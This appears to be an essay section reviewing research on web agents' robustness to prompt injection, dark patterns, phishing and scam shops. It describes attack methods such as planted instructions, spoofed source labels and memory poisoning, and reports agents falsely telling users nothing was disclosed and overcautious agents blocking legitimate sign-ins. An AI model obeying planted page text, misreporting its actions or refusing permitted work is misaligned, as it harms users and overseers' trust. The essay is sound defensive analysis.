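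In adversarial training of a classifier, the trainer must choose a set of perturbations in advance. Reasoning needs no such set, because an agent that works out what its user wants could reject an instruction unlike any it has seen. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes models more robust, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, without adversarial training on the test tasks. In the test most like web browsing, the model received a question and a page containing the answer. The researchers had added instructions to the page to output "COMPROMISED" instead. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. Longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance, unlike adversarial training of classifiers.

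The task was unusually clear, though, because no honest answer would be "COMPROMISED". Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous, such as when an attacker reworded a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering was allowed. Fake shops are often closer to this ambiguous case.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in open models. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), and about 75% when allowed 16,000. The prompt told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data, so it had a definite rule to apply as it reasoned. But longer reasoning was also more likely to contain the result of following the planted instruction, even if the final answer did not. That could be dangerous for an agent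 that uses tools while it is still reasoning.

More reasoning helps much less against a trained attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to plant instructions for GPT-5.6 Terra. Raising the defender's reasoning effort from low to high reduced the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 19.4% to 17.6%. On shopping tasks, the rate fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. The attacker was not retrained for each effort level, so one that adapted to the higher effort might have done better.

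### When reasoning helps the attacker

In some experiments, however, reasoning made models more vulnerable to planted instructions. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that switching on reasoning in Qwen-Flash raised the success rate of simple planted instructions from 33% to 66% on banking tasks, and also increased it on the other three sets of tasks. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goals but no better at detecting them.

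Agents can also fall for dark patterns more often when they reason for longer. When Cuvin and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the patterns' success rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone. With little reasoning, the agent dismissed this as marketing and chose another model. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later treated the message as a sign of quality and bought that air fryer. Some of the rise in the success rate may reflect competence, because the agent also completed more tasks with longer reasoning, and a weak agent may fail before a trick can work. OpenAI's o3 fell for dark patterns about equally often at every level of reasoning effort.

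An earlier experiment showed that a second check can also backfire. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* attacked GPT-4o-based agents by altering product pictures. One agent had a checker that reviewed each attempt and could trigger another. Another agent used a search that proposed several actions and scored them.

| Agent | Attack success, check receives clean input | Attack success, attacker also reaches the check |
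|---|---|---|
| No added check | 31% | 31% |
| Checker with a second attempt | 25% | 36% |
| Search over scored actions | 26% | 38% |

A checker beyond the attacker's influence blocked some bad actions. Once the attacker could influence it, the checker sometimes rejected good actions and recommended bad ones. These agents are old, but an attacker can still influence a checker that reads the same hostile page as the agent.

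Reasoning may also work best when combined with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) compared models that read images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The researchers told each model to ignore text in an image, while a PGD attacker altered the pixels to make it obey that text. The instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust model, but not against the model without adversarial training. In another model, longer reasoning added little robustness until the researchers adversarially trained its image-processing part. These experiments did not involve web agents, but if the same holds for web pages, reasoning will make adversarial training more useful instead of replacing it.

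Results from image classifiers therefore underestimate how well agents can resist planted instructions that plainly conflict with a clear request. It is not clear that this also holds for pages that give an agent false reasons to act, because an agent that reasons for longer may also make more use of those reasons.

### Giving the user more authority than the page

An image classifier has no basis for treating some pixels as more trustworthy than others, but a language model can learn which sources' instructions take priority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares the model to an operating system, which gives trusted programs more control than untrusted ones. It proposes training models to follow the higher-ranking source when instructions conflict. The usual ranking is the developer, then the user, then anything a tool returns, including web pages.

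The ranking works only if the software labels each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that the model gives more influence to anything with a trusted label, so an attacker who can make page text look like a user's message gains some of the user's authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that changing only the labels' format lowered the performance of leading models by more than 8%.

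Models also follow the ranking less reliably between users and web content than between developers and users. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models obeyed the developer over the user 84.6% of the time, but the user over a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. Several models were better at resisting planted instructions to take an unauthorised action than planted instructions to change the facts or language of an answer. Such an agent might refuse to add a £50 gift card but still tell its user something false about the kettle.

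The instruction hierarchy covers even instructions that nobody foresaw, so the record of image classifiers is too pessimistic a guide to how well agents can resist planted instructions. The hierarchy protects much less against false claims, because they aren't instructions. In *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), researchers added misleading criteria to a message that Gemma 3 27B was checking for spam. The criteria included no command or stated conclusion, but they changed the model's verdict in over 90% of cases, compared with about 30% for irrelevant text. The ScamWorld agents that paid because the user had asked them to were arguably following the hierarchy, but they mistook the user's goal for consent to the site's terms.

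### Checking elsewhere and asking the user

Agents can use outside evidence to overcome the limit on judging a shop from its page, so in principle the record of image classifiers is far too pessimistic a guide to what agents can do. The tests so far suggest that agents rarely look for such evidence unprompted. When Wu and colleagues allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult search engines and site-checking services, neither model did so in 100 runs. Agents rarely investigated the scam sites themselves either. After the main sign of fraud appeared, the agent opened a page of terms, reviews, contact details or company information in only 13 of the 492 runs in which it was deceived.

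Agents do better with a trusted source and instructions to use it. Ahmed and colleagues gave agents each service's official web address and told them to compare the link with it. Five of the seven models then leaked less often and completed more legitimate sign-ins. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate rose by 23.4 points. A more reliable clue can improve both kinds of accuracy, as expected from the bank transfer example.

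The agents still checked too narrowly. Without extra restrictions on how they compared addresses, many accepted the right site name over an unencrypted connection, which the benchmark counts as unauthorised. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted details in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of cases with a misspelled name. An unencrypted page may be genuine, so some of these leaks are less serious than sending a password to a scammer.

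General caution was a poor substitute for a specific check. When the user gave the agent a cautiously worded request to sort an inbox, the five closed models leaked details in at most 3.1% of phishing runs, but they also submitted the requested details in at most 4.2% of legitimate runs. The low rate on legitimate runs overstates the harm to ordinary work, since the user had not asked the agent to sign in anywhere. Even so, cautious wording that suits one task may stop an agent from doing another.

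Scammers can also control the outside sources an agent checks. An agent that searched for the fake ALDI shop's name might find only the scammer's advert. Developers would need to train agents to prefer sources the seller can't control, such as a company register or a web address saved from an earlier purchase.

An agent can also ask the user, which a classifier can't do. Users know whether they agreed to a new fee, so a short question could prevent many of the failures in ScamWorld. The benchmark can't measure this benefit because a run ends as soon as the agent sends a message. Users are less able to judge whether a shop is honest, and they can be fooled too, so the question should state the evidence, such as "The seller wants a bank transfer to a private person", instead of asking only whether to continue.

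### Refusing one step and finishing the task

An agent can reject a deceptive link and still do what its user needs. In Ahmed's recovery test, a phishing message concerned a real pending task, such as a bill, and the real site's address was in the agent's saved records or an earlier email. The agent succeeded if it signed in at the real site without sending anything to the fake one.

Success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7% over 672 cases. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate, but it leaked details in 10.4% of cases and neither succeeded nor leaked any in the other 61.9%. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything, but it never completed the sign-in either. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 38.1% of cases when its records contained the site's full address, but in only 17.3% when it had to find the site's name in an old email.

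Agents do better when the page offers a safe alternative. *AgentTell* (2026) studied websites that can infer private facts from what an agent clicks. When one option would have revealed the user's health provider, agents entered the information manually in 88.1% of sessions, which let them finish without revealing it. They were much worse at protecting other facts, such as the user's subscription plan. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

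The results from image classifiers are too pessimistic here, in that safety and usefulness need not conflict for agents. Most agents haven't learned to achieve both when they have to search for a safe alternative. Training could give full credit only for reaching the user's goal by a safe route, and partial credit for stopping when no such route exists.

### A small risk on every page

The number of steps can make the image record too optimistic. A classifier that failed on only 2% of attacked pictures would be remarkably robust. Suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of a harmful mistake on every page, and that its mistakes are independent. Its chance of at least one mistake over n pages is

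1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For 30 pages, this is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. To keep the risk over 30 pages below 1%, the risk per page would need to be about 0.03%.

The 2% must be an average over all the pages the agent visits, not the attack success rate on hostile pages. If only one page in 100 is hostile and 2% of attacks succeed, the risk over 30 pages is about 0.6%. An agent looking for the lowest price may encounter a higher proportion of hostile pages, since scammers can offer any price they like.

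Independence matters just as much. All of the following cases have an average risk of 2% per page:

| How the risk is distributed | Chance of at least one mistake in 30 pages |
|---|---|
| 2% of tasks fail on every page, the rest never fail | 2% |
| 90% of tasks have a risk of 0.5% per page, 10% have a risk of 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Every page has the same independent risk | 45% |
| No task ever contains more than one mistake | 60% |

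The risks seem to be concentrated in certain cases. In *Climbing the Hill*, with the defender at its middle reasoning setting, the attacker succeeded 18.3% of the time with one attempt and 45.0% of the time within ten. If the attempts were independent, the rate within ten would have been 87%. In ScamWorld, 186 of the 363 sites deceived none of the six models and 13 deceived all of them. If the choice of site made no difference, about 80 sites would have deceived no model and almost certainly no site would have deceived all six. The hardest sites looked like ordinary businesses and asked for ordinary payments.

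These results suggest that 45% is too high for an agent with an average risk of 2% per page. But they come from repeated attacks on one task and from different models on one site, not from one agent visiting 30 pages. An early page can make later mistakes more likely. The air-fryer pop-up influenced a choice the agent made after closing it, and in Ahmed's experiments, agents that gave a fake site their password often went on to supply identity and financial details on the next page.

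Harm can also build up without an obviously wrong step. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks that combine several permitted actions, and others that store false information in an agent's memory and affect a different task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests effects that accumulate across sessions, so a low risk on single tasks may not hold for an agent with a long memory.

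More steps also give the agent more opportunities to correct a mistake before it matters. An unwanted gift card in the basket costs nothing until the agent pays. If a check before payment caught four-fifths of earlier mistakes, the 45% risk would fall to 9%. The check should compare the order with the user's original request and with sources outside the shop, because a check that relies on the same pages may repeat the mistake.
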